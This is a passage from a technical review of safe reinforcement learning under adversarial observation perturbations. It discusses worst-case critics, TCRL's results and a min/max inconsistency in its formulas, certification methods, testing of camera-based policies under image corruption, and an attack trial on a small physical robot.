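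Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they subtracted 0.2 from the measured angle, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The result was the same when a learned model estimated the position and angle from camera images. The test illustrates the method but does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. In the camera run, the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the robust filter allowed for. Dean and colleagues also estimated the three constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can underestimate the constants but never overestimate them.

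### A critic that expects the worst perturbation

When there is no good model of the machine, training can estimate the worst-case cost from recorded steps. The cost critic in adversarial training assumes either accurate observations from the next step on or the perturbations of one attacker. A worst-case critic instead considers every action that any allowed perturbation could make the policy take. For a policy that doesn't randomise, this set is

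$$A_\epsilon(s) = \{\pi(\tilde{s}) : \tilde{s} \in B(s)\}.$$

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, developed the idea for reward. Their critic learns from the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_\epsilon(s')} Q(s', a'),$$

so it assumes the most harmful reachable action at every later step. For cost, the most harmful action is the one with the highest estimate, and the target becomes $c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

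A worst-case critic can detect slow attacks that an ordinary critic misses because it accounts for the whole sequence of false observations. The car that drives at 1.40 under a limit of 1.50 and gains 0.05 with each false observation is above the limit from the third step on. If the attacker can keep it there, the discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.99^2/0.01 \approx 98$.

Computing the reachable actions exactly is hard for a neural network, so Liang and colleagues compute bounds on them. They start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, the range of each unit in the network. The resulting ranges can be too wide. For example, suppose the action is $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ and the input $x$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The first term then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. Treating the terms as independent gives a range of 0 to 2 for the action,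 although it is always exactly 1. Better methods track how the terms vary together and would get this example right, but they still overestimate the range when a unit is on for some inputs and off for others.

The calculated set therefore contains every reachable action and usually some others. The extra actions can only lower the worst-case reward or raise the worst-case cost, so any error they introduce is pessimistic. They can also make the policy overly cautious, since it may avoid a state because of an action that no perturbation could cause. Liang and colleagues reduce the excess with a smoothness regulariser, weighted most heavily in states where the choice of action makes the biggest difference to reward.

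The method needs no extra episodes for an attacker. On a simulated two-legged walker, it earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training steps. In the Atari game BankHeist, it scored 754 under the strongest attack, while two earlier defences scored 489 and 508. Without an attack, it scored 1,220, which was 7% below the score of an undefended agent.

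The safe-side argument applies to the exact solution of the equation, but the trained critic is a neural network that learns from limited data. In the experiments, its estimates rose and fell with the actual reward under attack but were on a different scale, because training had normalised the rewards. Such estimates are enough to improve a policy, but checking a safety budget requires the absolute cost, which a critic that only ranks policies correctly can't provide.

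### TCRL and its results

*TCRL* applies the worst-case critic to cost and requires the estimated worst-case cost to stay within the budget. It also constrains how strongly rewards correlate from step to step during attacked episodes and how quickly their distribution changes. These two constraints are meant to keep an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards. But the attacker in the experiments uses critics and does not need past rewards, so it is unclear why the constraints should hinder it.

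The printed formulas contain a serious inconsistency. The worst-case cost is correctly defined as a maximum over the reachable actions, but the training loss takes a minimum. If the reachable actions have estimated future costs of 0, 4 and 30, the maximum is far over a budget of 5, but the minimum is 0, so a critic trained with the printed loss would rate the policy as within budget. The proof also uses a minimum, and even has a reward in place of the cost, which suggests that the formulas came from the reward version. The theorem still holds, because the same argument works with a maximum. Anyone who implements the method should use the maximum in the loss, but the paper does not state which version produced its results.

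The experiments use a ball and a car in the Run and Circle tasks, with 10 random seeds. The table compares *TCRL* with adversarial training against the maximum-cost attack. Each cell gives the mean reward before the slash and the mean cost after it. The coupled attack changes its perturbation gradually and is designed to lower the reward while raising the cost.

| Task | Adversarial training: no attack | Maximum-cost attack | Coupled attack | *TCRL*: no attack | Maximum-cost attack | Coupled attack |
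|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 559 / 0.8 | 724 / 8.6 | 522 / 25.3 | 669 / 0 | 754 / 15.6 | 709 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 1,008 / 0 | 1,155 / 4.6 | 962 / 29.3 | 1,032 / 0 | 1,155 / 6.6 | 1,155 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 154 / 3.7 | 114 / 2.7 | 116 / 2.8 | 161 / 0 | 178 / 7.6 | 177 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 762 / 0 | 856 / 0.4 | 598 / 0.4 | 760 / 0 | 862 / 0.7 | 900 / 0.2 |

Without an attack, *TCRL* had zero cost in all four tasks and a reward at least about as high as that of adversarial training. It also had zero cost under random noise and the action-difference attack. Under the maximum-cost attack, adversarial training had the lower cost in every task, and the *TCRL* policies exceeded 5 in three of the four. Discounting may explain part of this, because the worst-case constraint limits discounted cost. If cost is spread evenly over 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest of the three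 costs, 15.6, discounts to 6.7, and the other two fall below 5. But all three would still violate a budget of 5 on the undiscounted episode total.

The case for *TCRL* thus rests on its low cost under the coupled attack, which is poor evidence of safety because the attack worked badly against it. The attacker gives more weight to lowering the reward than to raising the cost, yet the reward of the *TCRL* policies rose in every task, by 18% in Car-Run, so the attacker would have met its main aim better by leaving the observations alone. The paper explains that a defensive policy gives up reward when there is no attack and benefits under one. That makes sense for an attack that pushes the car to drive faster, but not for one meant to lower the reward.

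The Car-Run figure is also hard to reconcile with the task. The undefended car earned 882 under the maximum-cost attack, with a cost of 282. In Run, faster driving earns more, so the car that earned 900 should also have been speeding, but its cost was only 0.2. The two results are consistent only if the undefended car's violations came mostly from leaving the corridor.

*TCRL*'s claim of a cost reduction of up to 190 times comes from the same task, where policies trained on random noise had a cost of 34.5 under the coupled attack. Adversarially trained policies had a cost of 0.36, twice the *TCRL* figure. The worst-case cost constraint seems to help, since removing it raised the cost under the coupled attack from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. *TCRL* doesn't include a maximum-reward attack, which would have been a harder test because it did more damage than the maximum-cost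 attack in several of the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

### Certifying a perturbation radius

A certificate is a proof about one trained policy. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) certifies a radius $\bar{\epsilon}$ such that no sequence of perturbations within it can take the policy from a known starting state to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This radius is a lower bound on the largest safe radius $\epsilon^*$, because $\epsilon^*$ itself is usually too hard to compute. The certificate allows no violations, so it is stricter than a budget on the average cost.

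Their policy has two parts. One network estimates the state from the observation, and another gives each available action a value for that state. The policy takes the action with the highest value. The algorithm, called TASC, works through a list of increasing radii:

1. Simulate the policy with accurate observations. If it reaches an unsafe state, return a radius of zero.
2. At each state along the way, calculate how far a perturbation of the current radius can shift the estimated state, and then the range of values each action can take. Keep every action that could come out on top.
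3. Simulate each of these actions and repeat step 2 for the states that follow, so that the possible paths form a tree.
4. If any path reaches an unsafe state, return the previous radius. If none does, certify the current radius and try the next one.

Suppose no perturbation within a radius of 1/255 can change any of the policy's actions. The tree then has a single path, and the algorithm certifies this radius if that path is safe. At 2/255, a perturbation at the third step could make a car accelerate instead of holding its speed. The algorithm follows this new path, and if that path ends in a collision, the certified radius is 1/255.

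The proof holds as long as step 2 includes every action that a perturbation could cause. If step 2 also includes no other actions, the certified radius differs from the true limit by at most one step in the list.

The assumptions are strong. The environment must be deterministic, and the simulator must provide the next state and sensor readings for any action in any state. The policy must choose from a finite set of actions. Training also requires the true state, which a simulator can supply. Driving in traffic would meet few of these conditions, because steering is continuous and other drivers react unpredictably.

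The horizon is also short. Wu and colleagues tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in three simulated driving scenarios, while an episode of Car-Run lasts 200 steps. One cannot simply repeat the certification every 15 steps during operation, because each run has to start from a known state, and the car's true state is unknown under attack.

Wu and colleagues report that the search explored less than 0.0001 of the full tree at a horizon of 10. Their cap of 500 nodes guarantees this, because the full tree has over 12 million nodes with five actions per step. Their finding that the search seldom reached the cap is more useful. At small radii few actions can change, so the tree stays small, but it could grow very quickly at larger radii.

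In these scenarios, neither undefended policies nor policies with standard adversarial training received a useful certificate. Standard adversarial training only teaches a policy to withstand particular perturbations, which may make the policy harder to attack without making it easier to verify. The training method with the best overall balance of reward and certified radius trains the networks to keep the calculated ranges narrow and separately penalises errors in the estimated state.

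The same tree could in principle support a cost budget. The algorithm would add up the cost along every path and report the highest total. It would have to search more of the tree because it could no longer stop at the first unsafe state.

### A certificate and a passed attack test

An attack test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, while a certificate gives an upper bound that no attack within its assumptions can exceed.

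Certificates and attacks work best together. If a policy has a certificate for perturbations up to 1/255 and an attack causes a collision at 3/255, the true limit lies between these values. It remains unknown whether the policy is safe at 2/255, because either the proof method is too cautious or the attack is too weak.

An attack test can cover whole episodes, many starting states, continuous actions and random events, none of which Wu and colleagues can certify. Both the test and the certificate depend on the simulator. If its braking distance is wrong, the certificate is no more reliable on the road than the test.

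A missing certificate can be a strong warning that a policy is unsafe, though it isn't proof. *VESPA* (2026) verifies small tree-shaped policies over the full length of a task, assuming accurate observations. For one task, it divided the possible starting states of six policies into regions and simulated 1,024 episodes from each region. Of the 2,737 regions without a proof, 98.6% contained an episode in which the policy missed its goal. The calculation was therefore too cautious in at most the other 39 regions. Such a close match shouldn't be expected for large neural networks or with observation errors, because both make the calculated ranges much looser.

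### Guarantees in terms of probability

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) considers guarantees that cover whole regions of states well suited to perception noise, but warns that exact verification can take exponentially many steps. Some newer methods therefore put an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe action instead of proving that none can occur. The survey describes PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method that does this without assuming a particular kind of noise. A low bound for each action still allows a high risk over a long episode. If the chance of an unsafe action is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 87%.

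*SPoRt* (2025) gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation during an episode after the policy or the environment changes. The bound is the known probability for the original system, multiplied at each step by a factor that depends on how large the change may be. With a factor of 1.01 over 200 steps, a probability of 0.1% grows to 0.7%. With a factor of 1.05, the result is over 17, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem could apply to small observation perturbations because they change how the policy acts, though it isn't specific to them.

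A buyer can get a statistical certificate for a policy even if the vendor doesn't supply its weights. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) runs the policy with random noise in its observations and actions, and counts an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the cost budget. This definition also catches policies that keep their cost low by crashing early or standing still. The method then uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate at a chosen confidence level. With no failures in 100 episodes, the limit at 90% confidence is 2.3%. With three failures it is 6.6%, so the policy would miss a target of 5%.

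These certificates hold only for noise like that in the test. They don't cover perturbations chosen by an attacker, or a constant sensor offset if the test noise has none.

Certifying the mean cost takes many more episodes. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only the range of the distribution. If the cost of an episode can lie anywhere between 0 and 200, then 1,000 episodes without a violation only show, at 90% confidence, that the mean is below 6.8. Certifying a budget of 5 would take 1,843 such episodes.

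## Testing policies that act on camera images

Most of the policies discussed so far receive a short list of physical quantities, such as speeds and distances. A policy that drives from a camera has to estimate these from pixels, and it can get them wrong if there is fog, the lens is dirty or the camera is slightly tilted. Many studies have measured how much reward such policies lose on altered images, but very few have measured cost.

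### What the encoder can lose

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a short vector of numbers, called features. In the camera-based constrained agents that *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses for comparison, the encoder reduces 8 × 84 × 84 numbers to 64 features. The policy, the reward critic and the cost critic are separate linear layers on top of these features, so an encoder error can affect all three. If fog makes a wall look far away, the policy may keep driving, and the cost critic may estimate a low cost for doing so.

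An image change can also hide a hazard while leaving the goal visible. *LS3* (2021), a paper on learning safe control from images, notes that the features that determine whether a robot is safe aren't readily apparent in images. Suppose a 64 × 64 image contains a square goal marker 20 pixels wide and a square post 4 pixels wide. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels leaves 91% of the marker's contrast at its centre, but only 10% of the post's. The robot can still steer towards the goal and collect reward, but it may no longer detect the post.

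Some image changes destroy information. If underexposure divides every brightness value by eight and the camera rounds the result, a floor at level 40 and a low step at level 43 both become level 5. No encoder can recover the step from that frame, however it was trained. A bright sign at level 200 becomes level 25 and still stands out. Other changes, such as a colour tint, keep the information but produce images unlike those in training, and better training can help with these.

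*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) placed photographic backgrounds behind a simulated point robot and its obstacles, then compared which images different encoders treated as similar. An encoder that captured only one-step relations kept the robot's position but did not group places with similar obstacles nearby. Another encoder, ACRO, grouped images by their backgrounds. The experiment did not measure safety cost, so it shows only that an encoder can preserve the robot's position without preserving the obstacles around it.

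### Why a pixel radius is a poor measure

A perturbation radius limits the change to each pixel, but the robot's behaviour depends on the resulting error in the features. Take an encoder that estimates the distance to a hazard as a weighted sum of 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who changes each pixel by one grey level, 1/255, in the most harmful direction shifts the estimate by

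$$\frac{21{,}168 \times 0.001}{255} \approx 0.083.$$

If the direction is random for each pixel, the typical shift is 0.00057, which is 145 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be only 2.6 for a state of seven numbers. Real encoders are not linear, but the example shows why random pixel noise can be a very weak substitute for an optimised attack.

A radius is also a poor way to model ordinary camera errors. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, although the scene has barely moved. A radius large enough to include this shift would include every possible image. Setting a radius on the encoded features instead doesn't solve the problem, because some feature vectors within it may not correspond to any image the camera could produce. This is true even for policies that receive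 encoded images directly, as on the physical robot in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

### Kinds of image change

It is better to test several kinds of image change, each with its own severity scale. The hazards, the robot's dynamics and the cost rule must stay the same across all tests.

Sensor corruptions include noise, blur, compression and poor exposure. *HOG-WAM* (2026), a study of robot arms, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels and then speckle noise, which grows with brightness. It models underexposure by multiplying the image by $2^e$, so $e = -3$ gives the division by eight in the example above. *NavTrust* (2026), a navigation benchmark, adds low light from localised sources, blobs that partly cover the image, and frames that turn completely black. Compression is worth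 testing separately because it discards fine detail, which may include small hazards. An image can also be accurate but late. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by repeating old frames for several steps.

*WZPlanner* (2026) varies weather and lighting by running the same work-zone scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. Testers using this method should check that simulated rain changes only the image. If it also makes the road slippery, longer braking distances could cause any extra collisions.

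Moving backgrounds and other distractors add content that is irrelevant to the task. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that resemble the target, in nine levels of difficulty, without changing the task or the target's motion. In a safety test, such objects must exist only in the image, because any that the robot can collide with are new hazards.

A change of camera pose can cause a consistent error in distance. A camera 0.5 m above the floor sees a point 2 m ahead at about 14 degrees below the horizon. If someone knocks the camera 2 degrees downwards, the point appears higher in the image. An encoder that still assumes the old angle would place it at

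$$\frac{0.5}{\tan 12.04^\circ} \approx 2.34\ \text{m}.$$

The robot then overestimates how much room it has by 34 cm. In a 64-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view, this error corresponds to a shift of only two pixels. *RobustVLA* (2025) tests much larger shifts, up to 15% of the image's height and width.

Optimised pixel changes extend the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks of Liu and colleagues to images. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the clean image and $s$ the true state, the maximum-cost attack searches for

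$$\arg\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} Q_c^{\pi}\big(s,\pi(f(\tilde{x}))\big).$$

When a policy acts on camera images, the attack's gradient passes through the critic, the policy and the encoder. The critic should receive the true state from the simulator, because a critic that shares the policy's encoder could miss the same hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark in which the policy and each critic can have different inputs, so a cost critic can use the state while the policy uses images. If the real camera supplies 8-bit images, the attack must also round the perturbed image to whole grey levels.

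### A test procedure

A tester can adapt the earlier attack test to images as follows:

1. Run the policy on clean images and check that its cost is within the budget.
2. Fix the starting positions, the hazards, the physics and the random seeds. Calculate reward and cost from the simulator's true state.
3. Alter the image after the simulator renders it and before the encoder receives it. For weather and camera pose, change only the renderer's settings.
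4. Repeat the episodes at several severities, and vary the share of altered frames separately.
5. Report reward and cost together at every severity, with episode lengths and the reasons why episodes ended.
6. Run an agent trained on reward alone through the same test.

The check on clean images matters because a camera-based policy can fail even when its input is unaltered. Tomilin and colleagues conclude in *CRAX* that learning safe policies from pixels remains largely unsolved.

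To check that the alteration affects only what the policy sees, the tester can record the actions from one episode and replay them with and without the alteration. The true states, rewards and costs should match exactly. If they differ, the alteration has changed the simulation as well as the image. In the main test, the policy should choose its own actions, because the robot's mistakes affect what it sees next. Recorded drives are a poor substitute for this test. *WorkIng* (2026), a driving benchmark, points out that replaying recorded data fixes the route progress, so it can't reveal a trade-off between progress and safety.

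Severity settings need the same care as a perturbation radius. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) uses a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels at one of its middle settings. This blur left the post in the 64-pixel image with 10% of its contrast. In a 224-pixel-wide image of the same view, the post is 14 pixels wide and keeps 70%. Blur should therefore be reported relative to the size of the smallest hazard the policy has to detect, as well as in pixels.

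Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested a standard image classifier on the corruptions in their navigation benchmark. Its accuracy was 69.8% on clean images, 35.8% in low light and 7.8% with speckle noise. They also found that corruptions affect navigation differently from object recognition, so you can't tell from the classifier's accuracy which corruption will harm a robot most.

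The share of altered frames can matter more than the severity of the alterations, as Zollicoffer and colleagues found for reward in CARLA. Many policies also combine several frames, so one corrupted frame can affect several decisions. If a policy uses the latest four frames and one frame in ten is corrupted at random, 34% of its decisions involve at least one corrupted frame. The tests should also include changes that start partway through an episode, when the robot is already moving. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* starts its corruptions between 30% and 70% of the way through a clean run and keeps them on until the end.

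A combined driving score can hide a safety failure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route.

The results must also include episodes that end early. *WZPlanner* keeps every run that ends because the car crashed, got stuck or left its route, and repeats only those where the simulator failed.

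### The comparison with a reward-only agent

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares agents trained on reward alone with constrained agents on six tasks in a 3D video game, where agents act on first-person images. The reward-only results show how much reward unsafe behaviour can earn. The table gives reward before the slash and cost after it, both measured at the easiest level on clean images. The reward-only agent uses PPO, which ignores cost, and the constrained agent uses PPO-Lagrangian with a PID controller for the cost weight.

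| Task | What causes cost | PPO | Constrained agent | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much | 9.7 / 109 | 9.0 / 50 | 7% |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 51.6 / 173 | 45.2 / 51 | 12% |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 50.8 / 52 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 25% |
| Collateral Damage | Harming neutral units | 78.6 / 41 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 45% |
| Precipice Plunge | Damage from falls | 243 / 476 | 232 / 44 | 5% |
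| Detonator's Dilemma | Harming units or itself | 29.7 / 14 | 26.5 / 5.3 | 11% |

In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward by descending a cave. PPO jumps straight down, while the constrained agent follows a winding path and takes much less fall damage. If a change in lighting made the constrained agent behave like PPO, its reward would rise by only 5%, but its cost would be almost eleven times as high.

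The comparison also helps to interpret a rise in cost. In Collateral Damage, the constrained agent's clean cost is 36 lower than PPO's, so if fog raised it from 5 to 23, the agent would have lost half of its safety advantage. If its cost exceeded PPO's under the same fog, the agent would have a more serious problem than temptation, such as losing the ability to aim.

The harder levels in HASARD cannot replace a test with altered images. In Armament Burden, for example, the second level adds distracting wall and floor textures along with obstacles and more complex terrain, so a higher cost could come from any of these.

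### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence concerns reward rather than cost. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions to a standard set of simulated control tasks. The agents tested performed poorly, and did worse as the distractions became more complex. Combined distractions were harder than their separate effects would suggest, so a policy that passes each test separately should also be tested with several distractions at once.

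The DMControl generalisation benchmark uses the same family of tasks. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes it as having mild and strong colour changes and video backgrounds. The hard video setting also hides the surface the robot moves on, so it removes information as well as adding distractions. Neither benchmark measures safety cost, so a high score on either is no evidence that a policy would stay within a cost budget.

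*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) measured both accuracy and collisions for a system that plans a car's path from several cameras. When the system had only the front view, its average path error rose from 0.59 m to 0.68 m and its collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, the path error rose to 4.7 times its original value and the collision rate to 20 times. In both tests, the collision rate rose proportionally more than the path error. The system planned from recorded drives, so its errors could not affect later images. It was also not a constrained reinforcement learning policy, and the test measured path error rather than reward.

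In *RobustNav*, agents moved through simulated flats under seven visual corruptions, including a cracked lens, dirt, low light and blur. They completed fewer tasks and collided more often. In one of the two tasks, the agent must reach given coordinates and receives its position and heading from separate, uncorrupted sensors, so a corrupted image can hide an obstacle without hiding the direction of the goal. Safety tests should look for this combination. However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated collisions as one aspect of behaviour, and the agents had no cost budget.

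The study by Zollicoffer and colleagues comes closest to the test needed here. They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that reports cost separately from reward. The agent had to avoid obstacles while reaching a goal in two tasks and pressing buttons in the third. It had three overlapping camera views, and the researchers corrupted one view at a time with noise, unstable brightness, glare or partial occlusion.

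The paper plots the agent's score and the ratio of score to cost, but not the cost itself. The ratio can't show whether an agent is within its budget. With a budget of 25, an agent with a score of 20 and a cost of 10 is within budget and one with a score of 60 and a cost of 30 is over it, but both have a ratio of 2. The agents were based on DreamerV3, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model of the environment. Its standard model predicts images, rewards and the end of an episode, but not cost, and the paper doesn't state that training enforced a budget.

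There seems to be no published table comparing cost on clean and corrupted images for camera-based policies trained to stay within a cost budget. Failures of constrained policies with numerical inputs are well documented, so similar failures are plausible with images, but their size is unknown.

### Augmentation

Augmentation alters training images so that the policy learns to ignore the alterations. In *RobustNav*, augmentation recovered only part of the lost navigation performance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend keeping the test corruptions out of training, because success on a familiar kind of blur is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar one. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) similarly tests agents on background videos that they did not see in training.

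The agents also adapted without supervision to the altered environment for about 166,000 steps, which again recovered only part of the loss. On a physical robot, this adaptation would itself be unsafe, because the robot would be driving with a policy known to be unreliable.

Augmentation can teach a policy to ignore information it needs. *VIBR* (2023) notes that an image's class label survives many strong transformations. Shifting an image by two pixels doesn't change whether it shows a cat, but for the camera described earlier, it can change an obstacle's apparent distance from 2 m to 2.34 m. If training randomly shifts the images and treats both positions as equivalent, the encoder may become less precise about distance. It could still use the horizon or a visible part of the robot as a reference, because these shift with the obstacle. Developers who use random shifts should therefore compare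 the clean cost of policies trained with and without them.

In Safety-Gymnasium, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested an agent trained with Gaussian noise, but they plotted only the ratio, so the effect of this training on cost is unclear. They measured only reward in CARLA, where the noise-trained agent was more stable than the original under moderate Gaussian noise but still deteriorated as more sensors failed.

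### Masking, segmentation and choosing between cameras

Segmentation replaces each object in the image with a plain colour for its type, which removes textures and other distractions. In *HASARD*, giving a constrained agent segmented images in the second level of Armament Burden increased its reward by 21% at a similar cost. Training adjusts the cost weight until cost is near the budget, so clearer images probably increase reward rather than reduce cost. The labels came directly from the game and were always correct, so the experiment did not test a real segmentation network, which could fail in fog or darkness.

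Masking removes objects or regions that seem irrelevant. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) warns that a previously irrelevant object can become critical to safety. If a box beside the path falls into it, a mask that still removes the box would hide a hazard the policy might otherwise have avoided.

An agent with several cameras can ignore a faulty one. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the state predicted by the learned model with the state inferred from each view, and call the discrepancy surprise. Their method ranks the views by surprise, removes the most surprising ones in turn, and acts on the combination with the least surprise. Training with randomly missing views prepares the agent to act without some of them. Across the Safety-Gymnasium corruptions, they report the highest performance for this method and a competitive ratio of score to cost.

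These tests always left at least one sensor unaffected, so they don't cover fog or darkness that affects all cameras. The method might also discard a view of a real hazard. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and only one camera sees them, that camera's view will differ most from the prediction. A safety test should include such sudden hazards on clean images, to check that the defence doesn't itself add cost.

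### Denoising

A denoiser is meant to restore a clean image before the policy receives it. In *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025) train one without changing the policy, using a learned model of what clean observations look like. The denoiser improved performance under several kinds of distraction, but they did not report cost.

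Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two ways to clean up images in a CARLA driving task. One blended the camera image with the image their model predicted, and the other used Restormer, an existing image-restoration network. Blending had the higher mean reward in nine of ten combinations of corruption and intensity, but all ten differences were smaller than the standard deviations, and the comparison covered only reward.

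A denoiser that makes images look normal could also remove an unusual hazard or fill in clear road where the camera captured no detail. Testers can check for this by measuring how often hazards remain visible after denoising, separately from image quality. If underexposure has already erased a low step, as in the earlier example, the image no longer contains the information needed to restore it reliably. Slowing down would then be safer than acting on a sharp image that omits the step.

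### Training the encoder to predict cost

An encoder is often trained so that the image can be reconstructed from the features it produces. In a 64 × 64 image, a hazard that covers 20 pixels takes up about 0.5% of the area, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. A moving background can cover most of the image and have far more influence on training.

Many methods reduce the influence of backgrounds, but most are evaluated by reward. *MInCo* (2025) lost the least performance of the methods compared when it moved from clean to moving backgrounds, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* also reports only reward. Bisimulation, in its usual form, treats two situations as equivalent if the same actions lead to the same rewards and to equivalent next situations. This criterion is risky for a constrained policy because it leaves out cost. In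 CRAX, for example, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard region. If entering the region affects neither the robot's movement nor its reward, bisimulation training does not require the encoder to represent the region.

One remedy is to make the features predict cost as well. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes two methods that do something similar. SafeSLAC adds cost prediction to a model of the environment and trains a safety critic. FCSRL trains features to be consistent with how the environment changes and with whether the policy can stay safe from a given state.

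Training the encoder to predict cost helps it retain information about hazards. In many driving tasks, however, cost is zero until a collision happens, so a policy that rarely crashes provides few examples from which the encoder can learn to recognise hazards. The distance to the nearest hazard, which a simulator can provide, would give a training signal at every step. An encoder that predicts cost well on clean images may still fail in fog, so training should also include altered images paired with the true cost or distance.

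*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses another source of information, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. In the hardest driving setting, with the densest traffic and the largest map, the method reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. The paper's subtitle describes safety gains without anticipation, so the improvement is not evidence that the pretrained model recognised collisions in advance. It is also not evidence of robustness to corrupted images. Testing that would require repeating the comparison at each severity of blur, darkness or fog.

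## Testing on real robots

Nearly all measurements of safety cost so far come from simulators. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* also includes a trial on a physical robot, in which the researchers perturbed the policy's observations and counted violations.

### A small robot on an indoor track

The robot was a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled platform that drove 300-step segments of an indoor track from a fixed start. An encoder compressed each camera image into 128 features. A PPO-Lagrangian policy received these features, the measured forward speed and the measured yaw rate (how fast the robot turns), and set the throttle and steering. The researchers trained the policy on the robot itself, with a budget that allowed speeding on 5% of steps. The reward and cost of a step were

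$$r_t = \min\{1,\, v_t/0.36\} - 10\,e_t, \qquad c_t = \mathbf{1}\big(|v_t| > 0.36\ \text{m/s or } |\omega_t| > 0.85\ \text{rad/s}\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the speed, $\omega_t$ is the yaw rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if an operator judges that the robot has left the track. Leaving the track ends the segment. The cost of a segment is the percentage of its 300 steps on which the robot broke a limit or was no longer driving.

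| Perturbation | Access to the policy | Radius | Segments ending off the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform random noise | none | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in the action distribution | none | 0.1 | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Largest change in the action | none | 0.1 | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Demonstration-guided attack | none | 0.1 | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
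| Highest estimate from the cost critic | cost critic | 0.1 | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Largest change in the action | gradients | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Demonstration-guided score | gradients | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Random noise | none | 0.2 | 0 of 9 | 7.9–9.0% |
| Demonstration-guided score | gradients | 0.2 | 9 of 9 | 88.4% |

The high costs come mostly from the robot leaving the track rather than speeding. Under the demonstration-guided attack, the robot stayed on the track for a median of 93 steps, and leaving at that point gives a segment a cost of at least 69%, even if the robot never drove too fast. At a radius of 0.2, the median was 35 steps, which alone gives a cost of 88.3%, almost exactly the reported mean.

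The policy's 9.0% cost without an attack doesn't mean it was over its budget. It was speeding on 4.2% of steps. The researchers added the yaw-rate limit when they scored the runs and set it at the 95th percentile of the unattacked policy's yaw rates, so about 5% of that policy's steps had to exceed it.

This trial shows that perturbed observations can make a constrained policy unsafe on real hardware. It doesn't reproduce failures that go unnoticed because the reward stays high, since the reward stops rising at the speed limit of 0.36 m/s and speeding earns no extra reward. A segment that ends off the track after 93 steps earns at most 83 out of a possible 300, so anyone monitoring the reward would notice the failure.

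When the attacker had the policy's gradients, an attack that changed the action as much as possible did as well as one guided by the learned safety score, probably because a large steering error in either direction takes the robot off the track. The safety score helped when the attacker had to use a stand-in policy. In that setting, the guided attack caused exits in 17 of 19 segments, compared with 10 of 25 for the two action-difference attacks combined (p = 0.001). Given the same gradients, the attack on the cost critic did worse than both the guided and action-difference attacks, because the critic's estimate hardly changed within the perturbation radius and following its slope mostly reduced the throttle.

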